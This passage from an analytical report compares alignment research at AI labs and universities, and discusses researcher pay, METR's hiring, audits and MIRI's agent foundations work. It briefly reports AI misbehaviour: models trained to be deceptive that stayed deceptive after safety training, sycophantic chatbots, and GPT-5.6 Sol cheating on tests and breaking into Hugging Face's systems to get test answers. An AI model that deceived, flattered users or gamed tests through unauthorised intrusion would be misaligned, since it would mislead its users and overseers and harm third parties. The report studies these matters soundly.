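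Academics' reuse of company tools and models is stronger evidence of a public benefit. Academics rely heavily on PyTorch and TensorFlow, free software that Meta and Google developed for building neural networks. Google also released BERT, a language model that many university groups could not have afforded to train. According to Besiroglu and colleagues, the number of papers at the NeurIPS conference that used or studied BERT or closely related models rose from 20 in 2019 to 65 in 2021.

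Companies also often make their work easier to reuse. Houssard found that company teams presented and documented their code better than university teams did, and that other programmers used it more. Coakley and colleagues found that papers with company authors have usually given fuller details of their methods, code and data since 2018, although the difference over the whole period from 2014 could be due to chance. They suggest that companies may now publish mainly when sharing the details no longer means giving up a competitive advantage. If so, published papers make companies look more open than they are, because the less shareable work goes unpublished.

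Free tools can also steer research. So many academics studied how BERT works that the subject got its own name, "BERTology". They could examine a large model without asking Google's permission, but Google had chosen which model to release. Companies produce 91 percent of the leading benchmarks, the standard tests researchers use to measure progress. Ahmed told Eastwood that when company benchmarks prevail, junior academics are more likely to follow industry's lead than to think about a problem differently.

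An alignment researcher at a university may depend on a company for both the model they study and the benchmark they test it on, even without taking its money. The benchmark is easier to replace, because a university group can write its own for far less than it would cost to train a frontier model.

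## Which alignment topics do companies study, and which do they leave alone?

AI companies mostly publish safety research on training models with feedback, testing them and interpreting how they work. They publish much less about how their products affect people after release, or about building AI in fundamentally different ways. A researcher who moves to a lab will probably work on one of the topics the lab already studies most. But counts of papers by employer don't follow individuals, so they don't show whether a job changed what someone studies.

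The usual explanation for the pattern is that companies favour research that improves their products. It fits some topics well and others poorly, and several topics that companies neglect are just as rare elsewhere.

### What three labs published

*Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024), a study for the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), covers 80 papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024. The researchers included a paper if it appeared on a lab's website or its first author worked at the lab, and they assigned each paper to the one approach that fitted it best. The papers fell under nine approaches, and none fell under two others, multi-agent safety and control.

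The final version of the study, from September 2024, covers 80 papers. An earlier version missed some papers because of a coding error, and the study's IAPS web page still lists the old total of 61 papers in eight approaches.

For each approach, Delaney and colleagues asked whether it would improve a company's reputation, help it comply with regulation or make its models more useful. The table shows their answers about usefulness and whether the number of papers fits them.

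| Approach | Papers | Benefit to products | Does the count fit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enhancing human feedback | 31 | Large and quick | Yes |
| Mechanistic interpretability | 19 | Indirect | Partly |
| Robustness | 10 | Allows higher-stakes uses | Yes |
| Safety evaluations | 9 | Some | Partly |
| Power-seeking tendencies | 3 | Could limit what models can do | Yes |
| Honest AI | 3 | Large | No |
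| Safety by design | 2 | Unlikely soon | Yes |
| Unlearning dangerous knowledge | 2 | Little | Yes |
| Model organisms of misalignment | 1 | Little | Yes |
| Multi-agent safety | 0 | Growing | No |
| Controlling untrusted AIs | 0 | Little | Yes |

Human feedback is the alignment topic that best fits companies' commercial interests. In its most common form, people rate a model's answers, and training makes answers like the highly rated ones more likely. Researchers developed this as a safety technique, and it also made chatbots far more helpful. Research on human feedback includes speculative methods such as debate, but Delaney and colleagues expected companies to concentrate on the methods that would produce benefits soonest. Someone who joined a lab to work on long-term oversight could therefore find more demand for improving the current method.

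Safety by design, which includes agent foundations, is an attempt to replace today's AI with systems whose safety is easier to establish. It is unlikely to improve products soon, and the first such systems may be less capable. Companies aren't the only possible funders, though. Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency has put £59 million into one branch of it, which aims for mathematical proofs that a system is safe enough.

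Product benefits don't explain interpretability research as well. Understanding a model might help a company build a better one, but most customers won't notice the research. Anthropic wrote roughly two-thirds of the interpretability papers, and Delaney and colleagues suggest that its values and history may be the reason. If the main cause were an incentive that all three labs shared, the other two should have produced more of this work.

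Honest AI is the clearest exception. A model that reliably reported what it knew would be valuable in medicine and finance, yet the labs published only three papers on it. They may have been put off because some of the methods were still very theoretical, or they may have kept useful results to themselves. The search found no papers on multi-agent safety, partly because it missed related work at DeepMind.

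Safety evaluations help companies satisfy regulators and make credible claims about their models, so companies have a reason to design tests that are easy to pass. Delaney and colleagues therefore thought governments and philanthropists should fund independent evaluations, even if companies run many of their own.

One of the three kinds of incentive can explain almost any paper count after the fact, so predictions are a harder test. Delaney and colleagues expected model organisms, multi-agent safety and safety by design to stay neglected, and control, honesty, power-seeking and unlearning to grow somewhat. A commenter on the LessWrong post of *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* asked why control wasn't listed as neglected, since it had no papers and companies seemed to have little reason to study it. According to the study, labs would probably take it up if outsiders showed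 that it worked. Labs did later take up control, which someone looking only at the benefit to products would probably not have predicted.

### Are the neglected topics common elsewhere?

If commercial incentives explain which topics the labs leave alone, we would expect researchers elsewhere to study those topics more. *How much of ML research is about AI safety* allows a rough check. It used a language model to classify the titles and abstracts of all 55,794 papers that three leading AI conferences accepted from 2019 into 2026, and found that 2,328 were about safety.

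Most of these papers came from outside the big labs. DeepMind appears on 107, OpenAI on 74 and Anthropic on 51, so at most about a tenth involve any of the three, though the search missed some affiliations. The count doesn't break topics down by employer, but the overall mix of topics is a reasonable guide to what researchers outside these labs publish at these conferences.

| Topic in the lab study (nearest conference topic) | Three labs, 2022–2024 | Conferences, 2019–2026 |
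|---|---|---|
| Human feedback (alignment training and scalable oversight) | 39% | 27% |
| Interpretability | 24% | 28% |
| Robustness (adversarial robustness) | 13% | 13% |
| Safety evaluations (dangerous capability evaluations) | 11% | 2% |
| Safety by design (agent foundations) | 3% | 1% |
| Model organisms | 1% | 0.2% |
| Multi-agent safety | 0% | 2% |
| Control | 0% | 0.4% |

The labs did relatively more work on feedback and evaluations, as the commercial explanation predicts. The gap in evaluations is probably smaller than it looks, because the conference count puts red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave) in a separate category, with 12 percent of the papers. Otherwise the two columns are similar. Agent foundations, model organisms and control were also rare at conferences, so companies' need for useful products can't be the whole reason these topics are neglected.

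The conference count leaves out blog posts, reports and workshop papers, so it misses some alignment work, perhaps more in theory and control than in interpretability. University researchers may also avoid a topic because they rely on companies' models and benchmarks, in which case commercial incentives would influence both columns.

The conference count also shows how quickly newcomers can enter the field. Safety papers rose from nine in 2019 to 999 in 2026, even though the 2026 figure covers only two of the conferences. Of the 954 papers from 2026 that could be checked, only 150 had a link to a safety organisation or funder on the study's list. Lab salaries haven't stopped the field from growing, although most newcomers seem to have gone into a few popular topics.

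### Before and after release

*Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed comparison of companies with universities. It covers 9,439 papers from January 2020 to March 2025 on generative AI, which produces text or images. The companies were Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, and the universities were Carnegie Mellon, MIT, New York University, Stanford, Berkeley and the University of Washington.

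Strauss and colleagues first searched titles and abstracts for words such as "safety", "bias" and "testing", which removed about half the papers. A language model then rejected about two-thirds of the rest, leaving 1,178 on safety and reliability. The model put each paper into one of eight topics. Strauss and colleagues divided the credit for each paper among its authors, so a company with two of four authors received credit for half a paper.

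After this adjustment, about 17 percent of the companies' papers were on safety and reliability (255 of 1,527), compared with 12 percent of the universities' (438 of 3,578). The comparison slightly favours Anthropic and OpenAI because it includes research posts from their websites but none from university websites.

Strauss and colleagues found that company papers most often covered testing and evaluation, followed by alignment, and that work on both grew quickly after 2022. Fewer papers covered privacy and security, interpretability, or ethics and bias. Policy, risks after release and the safety of AI agents got the least attention. Universities did much more of the influential work on ethics and bias than companies did. Company researchers increasingly treated bias as part of a model's personality that they should deal with before release, rather than as unequal treatment to measure once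 people were using the model.

The categories probably exaggerate the concentration on alignment. The alignment category includes making models functional and helpful, which covers much ordinary product development. The model also classified several well-known papers on sycophancy, a chatbot's tendency to flatter and agree with its user, as alignment, even though the definition of risks after release includes sycophancy.

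To look for gaps in research on AI systems after their release, Strauss and colleagues ran a separate keyword search of all the papers, including those not about safety. The rates below are calculated from their counts.

| Area | Company papers | University papers | Per 1,000 company papers | Per 1,000 university papers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, including made-up facts | 24 | 28 | 16 | 8 |
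| Medicine | 9 | 53 | 6 | 15 |
| Finance | 9 | 36 | 6 | 10 |
| Misinformation | 8 | 53 | 5 | 15 |
| Disclosure and auditing | 7 | 15 | 5 | 4 |
| Persuasion, sycophancy and similar behaviour | 6 | 16 | 4 | 4 |
| Advertising and hiring | 5 | 16 | 3 | 4 |
| Copyright | 2 | 3 | 1 | 1 |

Companies wrote about accuracy at twice the universities' rate, and inaccuracy is the fault on this list that most obviously makes a product worse. They wrote about misinformation at about a third of the universities' rate. Both findings support the commercial explanation. But the two groups wrote about persuasion and sycophancy at about the same rate, and neither had a paper on addiction or on people forming relationships with chatbots. Universities have no chatbot sales to protect, so their lack of papers on those last two topics needs another explanation. They may not be able to get the data, since only the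 companies can see how millions of people use their products.

The medical search used only the terms "hospital", "clinician" and "health insurance", so it would have missed a paper about patients or diagnosis that contained none of them. University researchers also write more about medicine, whether or not safety is involved.

All these areas together made up 4 percent of company papers and 6 percent of university papers. The team's own summary, the AI Disclosures Project's *We analyzed over 9,000 Generative AI Papers…* (2025), uses the first figure to claim that 96 percent of corporate "safety" outputs stop at concerns that arise before release. That is a mistake, because the 4 percent is a share of all the companies' generative AI papers, most of which are not about safety. If the proportion of safety papers in each area was the same for both groups, these areas made up roughly 12 percent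 of company safety papers and 19 percent of university ones, which is a real gap but a much smaller one than the summary suggests.

Strauss and colleagues also used language models to estimate that only 15 to 35 percent of the testing papers dealt substantially with conditions after release. The share differed little between companies and universities.

The abstract of the journal version, *Real-world gaps in AI governance research* (2026), gives both commercial pressure and concern about existential risk as reasons why attention to problems after release has declined. Much alignment and evaluation research grew out of the fear that a powerful AI could cause a catastrophe by itself, which directs attention to the model rather than to how people use it. A count of papers can't show whether a lab researcher tested a model for deception because a customer would want that or because the researcher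 thought deception could be disastrous.

Lawsuits may now be changing companies' incentives. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) reports a growing number of wrongful-death claims alleging that chatbots encouraged users to harm themselves. Such claims give a company more reason to study the problem, but also more reason to keep the results private. As Delaney and colleagues point out, courts are more likely to find a company negligent if there is proof that it knew of a danger.

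### Research that embarrasses the company

Labs sometimes publish findings that make their own methods look bad. Anthropic researchers reported in 2023 that models often prefer a well-written answer that agrees with the user to a better one that doesn't, probably because of training on human feedback. Earlier Anthropic work had found that more of this training could make some behaviour worse, for example by strengthening a model's political views. These results are awkward for a company that sells a chatbot, because human feedback did more than any other technique to make chatbots commercially successful.

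Anthropic also pioneered model organisms, models that researchers train to misbehave in order to study the problem. In one experiment, models trained to be deceptive generally stayed deceptive after standard safety training. Delaney and colleagues thought this work ran against a company's interests because it could alarm the public, encourage regulation and create legal liability. They noted that Anthropic might continue it anyway.

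These papers show that companies don't publish only what flatters them, but commercial interests could still influence what they publish in subtler ways. A company that understands sycophancy can build a better chatbot, and candour may impress the researchers it wants to hire. The deceptive models were also built for the experiment, so the result was less damaging than finding that Anthropic's own product was lying to customers. A commenter on the LessWrong post about the IAPS study proposed another motive. If researchers tried to create misaligned models and found it difficult, that would suggest alignment is easier than feared and weaken the case for regulation.

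Companies don't always deal with a problem after research on it is published. In spring 2025, users complained that an update to OpenAI's GPT-4o model had made it sycophantic. OpenAI said, as quoted by the AI Disclosures Project, that it had no specific evaluations tracking sycophancy when it released models. It was researching closely related problems, such as emotional reliance, but that research wasn't part of the release process and didn't prevent the sycophancy. The AI Disclosures Project blames competition for market share, while the AI researcher Nathan Lambert thought it was an honest technical mistake.

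### How much of the labs' output is safety work?

A lab could study the right topics and still do too little safety research overall. *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* (Finke, 2026) estimates the share of research devoted to safety at three labs. Finke collected the titles of 59 OpenAI posts from 2016 to 2025, 86 Anthropic posts from 2021 to 2025, and 233 DeepMind papers from 2023 onwards. Google's Gemini model estimated from each title how likely the work was to be about safety, capabilities or something else. Finke counted the work as safety if its safety probability rounded up to one, then fitted a trend for each lab.

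Finke's *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* found that the safety share of published research rose at OpenAI, rose slightly at DeepMind and fell clearly at Anthropic, which has the strongest reputation for safety. But readers pointed out serious problems with the data. Many of Anthropic's safety posts appear only on a separate alignment blog that Finke left out. DeepMind publishes a lot of general science, which lowers its safety share. All three labs keep most of their work on improving frontier models secret.

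The safety share of a lab's published work can fall even if its research stays the same. Suppose a lab has 100 projects, 20 of them on safety. If it publishes ten safety projects and ten others, safety makes up half of its published work, though only a fifth of its research. If it publishes 30 of the other projects instead of ten, the published share falls to a quarter. Finke acknowledges that something like this could explain the decline in Anthropic's safety share, since the teams behind products such as its coding tool have become more vocal.

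The *AI Safety Index* relies on expert judgement as well as counting. Its seven reviewers graded nine companies on evidence gathered up to June 2026. The highest grade in the category that includes technical safety research and support for outside researchers was a D+, which went to Anthropic and OpenAI. The category also covers companies' strategies and internal monitoring, so the grade doesn't reflect research alone. Some reviewers questioned the emphasis on interpretability and on monitoring a model's written reasoning, because detecting a problem doesn't prevent it. The amount of research a company does on a topic may therefore be a poor guide to how well it is managing the risk.

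### What the counts miss

Unpublished work probably distorts the comparison between topics. Delaney and colleagues note that competitors could copy research that makes models both safer and more capable, and attackers could learn from research on robustness, so labs have good reason to hide both. Both are useful for products, so the published record may make companies look less commercially driven than they are. If companies also suppressed unflattering results, that would have the opposite effect.

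Paper counts also don't account for project size. Dividing credit among authors shows which employers contributed, but a project with 50 authors still counts the same as one with two. Counting citations instead would give more weight to company papers, which averaged 78 citations in Strauss and colleagues' sample, compared with 22 for university papers. That gap reflects the companies' influence but not how many people worked on each topic.

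For the question of pay, the studies' biggest omission is nonprofits. Strauss and colleagues compared companies with six universities, and the IAPS study covered only labs. A METR or Redwood paper would appear in the Strauss sample only if it had a co-author at one of the 11 institutions. Yet in the conference count, MATS, the nonprofit fellowship programme, was the main organisation behind 48 safety papers, compared with 42 for Google DeepMind. Strauss and colleagues also used search terms such as "language model", which would exclude most agent foundations papers, whoever wrote them.

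A better study would sort the work of labs, universities and nonprofits into the same narrow topics and weight each project by staff time. It could then show which topics researchers are less likely to work on after leaving an independent group for a lab.

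## Where do alignment researchers go, and is pay the reason?

Most people who train in alignment and later report on their careers still work in the field, but the published figures don't show how many are at labs. Evidence on why they chose their employers is even scarcer and comes from a few surveys and interviews, one nonprofit's trouble with hiring, and public statements by people who changed jobs.

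### Where new researchers end up

In early to mid 2024, MATS asked people from its first four fellowship programmes what they were doing. Of the 72 who replied, 49 percent had a job or internship in alignment and 29 percent were doing alignment research independently. Only one was working on AI capabilities, which means making models more powerful.

The survey was answered by 46 percent of the alumni, and people who have left a field have less reason to answer a survey about it. If none of the alumni who didn't reply were working on alignment, the share of all alumni working on it would be 36 percent instead of 78.

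The survey's categories also don't separate labs from independent groups. A job in alignment could be at Anthropic, a university or a nonprofit such as the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where one respondent worked on agent foundations. Two late replies brought the number of people in the capabilities category to three. Two of the three worked at Anthropic on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of text, and one of those two also did alignment work. Three people are too few to show how often a lab job leads away from alignment.

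Another survey, in the third quarter of 2025, drew 123 replies. MATS warns that engaged and successful alumni were more likely to respond. The survey's breakdown by type of employer also contradicts the accompanying text, so it can't show how the fellows divided between labs and independent groups.

Arb Research estimates that more than 500 people work full-time on tuning models' outputs, most of them in labs. The estimate leaves out other alignment research, so it doesn't show what share of the whole field works in labs.

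Someone could get a better count by looking up the online career profiles of everyone in each MATS cohort, as Miserocchi and colleagues did for computer scientists. That would include the people who didn't answer the surveys. If the share of each cohort taking lab jobs grew as lab pay rose, that would fit the claim that pay influences where researchers work, but it would also fit the simpler explanation that the labs had more vacancies.

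### Who gets to start a new agenda?

In late 2025, MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders from labs, nonprofits, think tanks, small companies and government bodies. Technical organisations had major difficulty finding senior people who could supervise others. A group with money for ten junior researchers can't use them well if only one person is able to train them, so it looks for people who need little supervision.

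There is no shortage of beginners. About 2,200 people applied for the summer 2026 fellowship, according to MATS, and about 120 received offers.

MATS calls researchers who quickly run experiments within an established agenda "Iterators", and those who create new lines of research "Connectors". The technical employers it interviewed strongly preferred Iterators, although MATS thinks training more people to set agendas might do more for the field. Most of these employers expected Connectors to become more valuable within two years, as AI takes over more of the day-to-day experiments.

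Hiring habits would hold back new agendas even if every employer paid the same. Most vacancies are for people who will extend existing work, and mentors tend to know their own agendas best. Employers also rely heavily on recommendations from researchers they already trust, so someone with an unfamiliar idea may struggle to find one who can judge it.

Suppose a field has ten mentors who can each train three people, and only one mentor works on a new agenda. That agenda then has three of the 30 training places. Doubling junior researchers' pay would attract more applicants for those three places, but it wouldn't increase the number of places.

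Pay could still explain the shortage of mentors. If the new agenda's only mentor takes a lab job and stops training people, all three places disappear. MATS doesn't list pay among the constraints its interviewees described, but the interviews were about how training programmes could prepare candidates better, so pay may not have come up.

Some newcomers found their own organisations. In the 2024 survey, MATS alumni credited the programme with helping to start Apollo Research, Timaeus, Cadenza Labs and PRISM Eval. The respondent from Timaeus thought something like its agenda would probably have appeared anyway, but more than a year later. Founders give up a secure salary, so lab pay may discourage people from starting organisations more than it draws staff away from existing ones. Nobody has counted the people who considered founding a group but took a lab job instead.

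### METR's unfilled jobs

In August 2026 Business Insider reported that METR couldn't find enough people even with salaries of up to $503,000. According to 金融界's *年薪50万美元都招不到人，AI安全行业陷入人才短缺困境* (2026), a Chinese account of that report, METR had 35 staff and its founder, Beth Barnes, wanted to make the team many times larger. Barnes said METR could raise the money but was limited by the supply of people. Neev Parikh, a METR researcher, said the shortage restricted how many questions the team could study, especially about models' internal reasoning.

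One interpretation is that pay doesn't matter much. If half a million dollars a year doesn't attract enough people, perhaps very few have the skills. Candidates have also had time to learn about METR's high pay, since an older advertisement gave a range of $209,000 to $555,000.

The other interpretation is that the advertised figure leaves out stock, the part of lab pay that matters most. METR's president, Chris Painter, said METR's pay was close to the companies' but came without stock. Epoch AI estimates that typical total pay at a frontier lab is about $1 million a year. Even METR's best-paid vacancy offers roughly half of that, so a candidate who chose METR could be giving up about half a million dollars a year.

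METR's hiring records could help decide between these interpretations. If ten candidates a year pass its tests and nine accept, higher pay would add at most one person a year from that group, and the shortage would be mainly of people with the right skills. If 40 pass and 30 turn METR down for labs, the equity explanation looks much stronger, although the labs' computing power could also be the attraction. Some strong candidates never apply because they assume METR can't match their lab pay, so the records would understate the effect of equity.

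An employer with access to money may still hold back from offering more, because a higher offer to new recruits can oblige it to raise everyone's pay. Suppose METR wanted five more researchers. At $500,000 each, they would cost $2.5 million a year. If it had to offer $800,000 and also gave its 35 existing staff a $300,000 raise, the total extra cost would be $14.5 million a year, or $2.9 million for each new researcher. A group in that position could have money for more staff and still be unable to compete with the labs.

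Barnes's account deserves some weight, since the head of a charity usually has more reason to tell the public that it needs money. But her account is also a good recruiting message, and it doesn't show what would happen if METR offered $1 million.

### Researchers who left the labs

Barnes left OpenAI in 2022 and founded METR. At the end of August 2026, Joe Benton left Anthropic to join it. International Business Times' *More Researchers Are Quitting Anthropic And Google* (2026) reported that Josh Engels, of Google DeepMind, was also moving into independent safety research after raising concerns about increasingly capable systems. Another Anthropic researcher, Jacob Coxon, resigned in September. Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, reported that Coxon gave up equity to leave.

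Benton argues that competition leads every frontier company to invest too little in safety, because the consequences of falling behind are too severe. Coxon made a similar point to Mills about companies cutting corners under pressure to race. Neither explanation involves pay, but people who leave well-paid jobs for less money will nearly always have other reasons, and people who stay for their shares are unlikely to publish essays about it.

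Moves to labs usually get less attention than moves away from them, though a few are well known, such as the philosopher Joe Carlsmith's move to Anthropic. A fair comparison requires the number of people who could have moved in each direction as well as the number who did. Ten departures would be half of a safety team of 20 but about 3% of a team of 300.

In October 2026 Yoshua Bengio publicly urged people who prioritise safety to leave the frontier companies. His appeal didn't change lab pay, so a rise in departures soon afterwards would suggest that arguments can persuade researchers to leave without a change in pay. But Coxon had resigned only a month earlier, and Bengio's own organisation, LawZero, had new government funding, so researchers could have been responding to Coxon's warning or to the prospect of new jobs.

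A reasonable objection to Bengio's advice is that if the most worried researchers leave, safety teams will have fewer people willing to challenge their companies. Whether that loss outweighs the gain to independent groups depends partly on how much influence those researchers had inside their companies, which outsiders can rarely judge.

### What labs offer besides money

Researchers who want to study the most advanced models have traditionally had to work for the companies that build them, but this is now less true. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon have given METR access to models and free usage for its research. In October 2026 Anthropic also gave six METR employees office space, company equipment and internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

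Under the arrangement, Anthropic could remove non-public information from what the team published. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, but let METR share its main conclusions about risk. Anthropic said it wanted to protect information that could help other developers move faster. Anthropic's employees can't publish such information freely either, so for someone choosing between the two jobs, the redactions mainly reduce METR's advantage in openness.

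Some work can still be done only at a lab. One example is adding a safety method to a commercial model, which means reducing harmful answers without making the model worse at coding or following instructions. The people MATS interviewed said nobody could study this outside the frontier labs. But labs mostly fill these jobs with their own engineers, so a new alignment researcher who joined a lab to do this work might not get to do it.

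Colleagues matter as well. In the 2024 survey, 82 percent of MATS alumni said their peers provided a large part of the programme's value, and 72 percent said the same of mentorship. One described independent research as "incredibly grueling and lonesome". Another found short-term grants too stressful. A lab job would solve both problems, but so would a permanent nonprofit job at half the pay.

Others hope to influence a company's decisions, and METR's work with OpenAI shows how limited an outsider's influence can be. 金融界 reports that METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, found that it repeatedly cheated on difficult tests, and told OpenAI before the model's release. In July, OpenAI disclosed an incident involving GPT-5.6 Sol in which its models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to get test answers. METR's warning hadn't prevented this, though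 an employee's warning might not have either, and OpenAI did ask METR and Redwood to help investigate afterwards.

Many researchers probably have several of these motives at once. One MATS alumnus who was about to join Anthropic's model organisms team wanted to contribute to useful alignment work, gain experience with frontier models and, last on the list, "build career capital, savings, etc." But people may put their nobler reasons first when writing to the charity that trained them.

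Some junior researchers will accept low pay for a good opportunity, at least briefly. Thirty percent of the MATS alumni would have taken part without a stipend. But a short fellowship can lead to a well-paid job, so this doesn't mean they would work unpaid for years.

### How a survey could separate pay from the rest

Alignment researchers' job offers would be harder to interpret than those of Stern's biologists, because labs tend to provide more money, more computing power and better access to models together. If everyone with offers from both a lab and an independent group chose the lab, the data couldn't show which of these advantages led them to do so.

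A survey could get around this by adding hypothetical offers. It might ask researchers to choose between a lab job at a nonprofit salary and a nonprofit job with lab pay and access to unreleased models. After enough such choices, statisticians can estimate how much each feature contributes to a job's appeal. With invented numbers, the result might be

appeal = 0.4 × *pay* + 0.6 × *access* + 0.4 × *computing* + 1.5 × *independence*

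Pay is in units of $100,000 a year, and each of the other features is 1 if the job has it and 0 if it doesn't. Access to unreleased models would then be worth 0.6 ÷ 0.4 = 1.5 units of pay, or $150,000 a year. If *d* is the lab job's appeal minus the nonprofit job's, a standard model of such choices gives

share choosing the lab = 1 / (1 + e^(–*d*))

Suppose a lab pays $500,000 more than a nonprofit and offers access and computing power, while only the nonprofit offers independence. The table shows what would happen if the nonprofit matched the lab.

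| What the nonprofit matches | *d* | Share choosing the lab |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.5 | 82% |
| Access and computing | 0.5 | 62% |
| Pay | –0.5 | 38% |
| Pay, access and computing | –1.5 | 18% |

In this example, pay matters more than equipment, but both affect the result. Real answers could reverse that order and would probably differ between research agendas.

People may exaggerate their idealism when no money is at stake, so the survey should also record the offers they have received, which ones they took, and what they expected the equity to be worth when they decided. It should include researchers who refused to interview at labs, whom Stern's method would miss.

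### Would required audits draw people out of the labs?

Governments could influence whether researchers choose labs or independent groups by making companies pay for outside checks. Painter told Business Insider that more lab employees might be willing to join METR, even without stock, if there were a clear regulatory system. He thought the field could then grow very quickly.

Such rules are becoming more likely. According to CalMatters' *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026), California and dozens of countries want mandatory AI audits. Irwin's *Independent AI auditors have a recruitment problem* (2026) reports that Illinois passed a law in July 2026 under which auditors check whether companies keep their own safety promises. A stricter Massachusetts bill, still before the legislature in November, would add independent evaluations of catastrophic risk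 about every four months.

The immediate problem is staffing. Irwin reports that too few people have the right skills for a system as demanding as the Massachusetts one. If six companies each needed three evaluations a year, and each evaluation occupied five people for two months, the work would require 15 full-time staff, not counting the yearly compliance audits. That is more than two-fifths of METR's staff in August.

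New audit organisations might at first recruit from existing independent groups at least as much as from labs. Fortune (2026) reported that the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), which designs standards for audits, was seeking $13 million to cover 14 staff for two years. That is about $464,000 per person per year for all its costs, so its average salary must be lower. AVERI could offer more than a university or a less wealthy nonprofit, but not more than a lab's full pay package.

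Audit fees could eventually support higher pay, but they could also make auditors dependent on the companies they check. METR takes no money from frontier labs or their employees. In *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026), the Federation of American Scientists objects that companies still choose their own outside assessors, and proposes a separate body to provide accreditation and funding. If that body paid the auditors, they could earn more without depending on the companies they check.

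Hiring from labs can also make evaluators seem less independent. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that some White House officials and AI executives consider existing evaluators too close to the leading companies. Critics singled out individuals at METR, in part for such ties. One of the lead investigators of the Hugging Face incident is married to Paul Christiano, who later joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation. Barring recent lab employees from audits would reduce this concern, but it would also exclude many of the people who know the systems best.

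Auditors may have to give up investments too. Barnes sold all her OpenAI equity to avoid a real or apparent conflict of interest with METR's work. A lab researcher who had to do the same before joining an auditing group would miss any later rise in the share price, so the move could cost them more than the difference in salary.

Audits would also favour some research agendas over others. Most of the new jobs would be in evaluating models and checking companies' safeguards, and some could go to consulting firms such as Booz Allen, which already evaluates AI systems for clients. Krywko reports in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that AI systems are changing faster than the methods for evaluating them, so there would also be research to do. Agent foundations would gain little, and could lose people if its researchers took audit jobs for the pay or security.

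Representatives Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer told Irwin's publication, Transformer, that they were drafting a bill to have the government do some of the auditing while independent organisations grew. That would give the field more time to train people. The government would still have to recruit its own auditors, which could be hard if it paid as far below the labs as Britain's AI Security Institute does.

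## What happened to particular alignment agendas?

Labs have little use for agent foundations and could pay its researchers far more to study something else, so it should be among the first agendas to suffer if lab pay decides which ones last. The best-known organization working on it dropped it in 2024, but the people who made that decision gave reasons other than pay. The turning points in the other agendas also had more to do with disappointing results, large grants or a shortage of computing power than with pay.

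### Agent foundations after MIRI

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit, has changed course several times. Its founders started it in 2000 to build smarter-than-human AI as quickly as possible, assuming that greater intelligence would bring greater morality. One of them, Eliezer Yudkowsky, concluded that this was wrong, and MIRI turned to alignment around 2003. It made agent foundations its main focus in 2013. From 2017 it put most of its effort into a separate, engineering-heavy programme. Nate Soares, who led MIRI in 2020, wrote that year that the newer programme had "largely failed", as quoted in MIRI's *2024 Mission and Strategy Update*.

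MIRI's agent foundations team continued, but MIRI made no effort to expand it in 2021 and 2022. In *Why I'm joining Anthropic*, a departing MIRI researcher wished MIRI would hire more researchers and thought its standards were too high. The team was therefore small partly by MIRI's choice.

MIRI's 2024 update announced that policy and communications would probably take priority over research. MIRI thought it "very unlikely" that alignment researchers could make progress fast enough to prevent human extinction, and it wanted governments to agree to halt work on smarter-than-human AI. When it polled most of its researchers in autumn 2023, their median estimate was that artificial general intelligence (AGI) was nine years away, about as long as MIRI had already spent on agent foundations.

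One employee, Lisa Thiergart, added a dissent to the update. She thought research was MIRI's greater strength in the medium to long term, and that its experience with agent foundations could help it develop theory for safety standards.

The team left MIRI at the end of June 2024 to work as independent researchers. MIRI (2024) wrote that Soares and Yudkowsky, who had set up the team, had become pessimistic about "this type of work yielding significant results within the relevant timeframes". MIRI considered keeping the team within its legal entity with separate funding, but decided against it.

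That explanation combines doubt about the research with a belief about how much time is left. If time had been the only problem, MIRI would have had good reason to keep the team, because the pause it was campaigning for would give theorists more time. A reader made this objection in the comments on MIRI's June 2024 newsletter, and a MIRI employee replied that its leaders "didn't have enough aggregate hope in Agent Foundations in particular", although MIRI still sponsored some other alignment research. Doubt about the agenda itself seems to have mattered a good deal.

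A shortage of money didn't force the decision. MIRI spent between $5.4 million and $7.7 million a year from 2019 to 2023, and expected to spend $5.6 million in 2024. It ended that year with just over two years of reserves, more than it had usually held when it ran fundraisers.

Grants became important after the team left MIRI. In *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding*, team member Abram Demski wrote that he had been out of a job for over a month and had not secured funding. He opened a Patreon page so that people could support his work with regular payments. Supporters also set up the Agent Foundations Field Network to help former MIRI researchers, but it attracted only small grants, and the researchers mostly had to apply for money separately.

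Demski's case is a rough test of the pay explanation, since he had no salary and almost any lab job would have been a large raise, yet he stayed with his subject. According to *Understanding Trust project update*, he got grants and donations for 2025 and 2026 and was looking for funding for 2027. He also supervised four people in a 2025 training programme, two of whom became co-authors of a paper, and planned to mentor for MATS in summer 2026. But he may never have had a lab offer to turn down, and one person's choice can't show what the rest of the team would have done.

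Agent foundations has kept some of its researchers and gained a few newcomers, but lost the institution that employed them. A researcher on yearly grants can supervise a student for a summer, but can't easily promise them a job afterwards.

### Interpretability in and out of the labs

Interpretability has done well in almost every kind of organization. Chris Olah and colleagues developed the circuits approach at OpenAI, and Olah later co-founded Anthropic, which became the largest producer of interpretability papers among the three main labs. University teams, nonprofits such as Timaeus and start-ups such as Goodfire also work on it. Researchers can do much of this work with models that anyone can download, but they usually need a lab's cooperation to study the newest commercial models.

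Labs have become better able to use the results. Anthropic says it applies its methods to real models to detect unsafe behaviour or dishonest reasoning. One method trains Claude to translate its internal activity into readable text. Anthropic also helps to train newcomers, and its June *Circuits Updates* (2026) includes work by its fellows. A mentor who joins a lab can therefore still teach outsiders.

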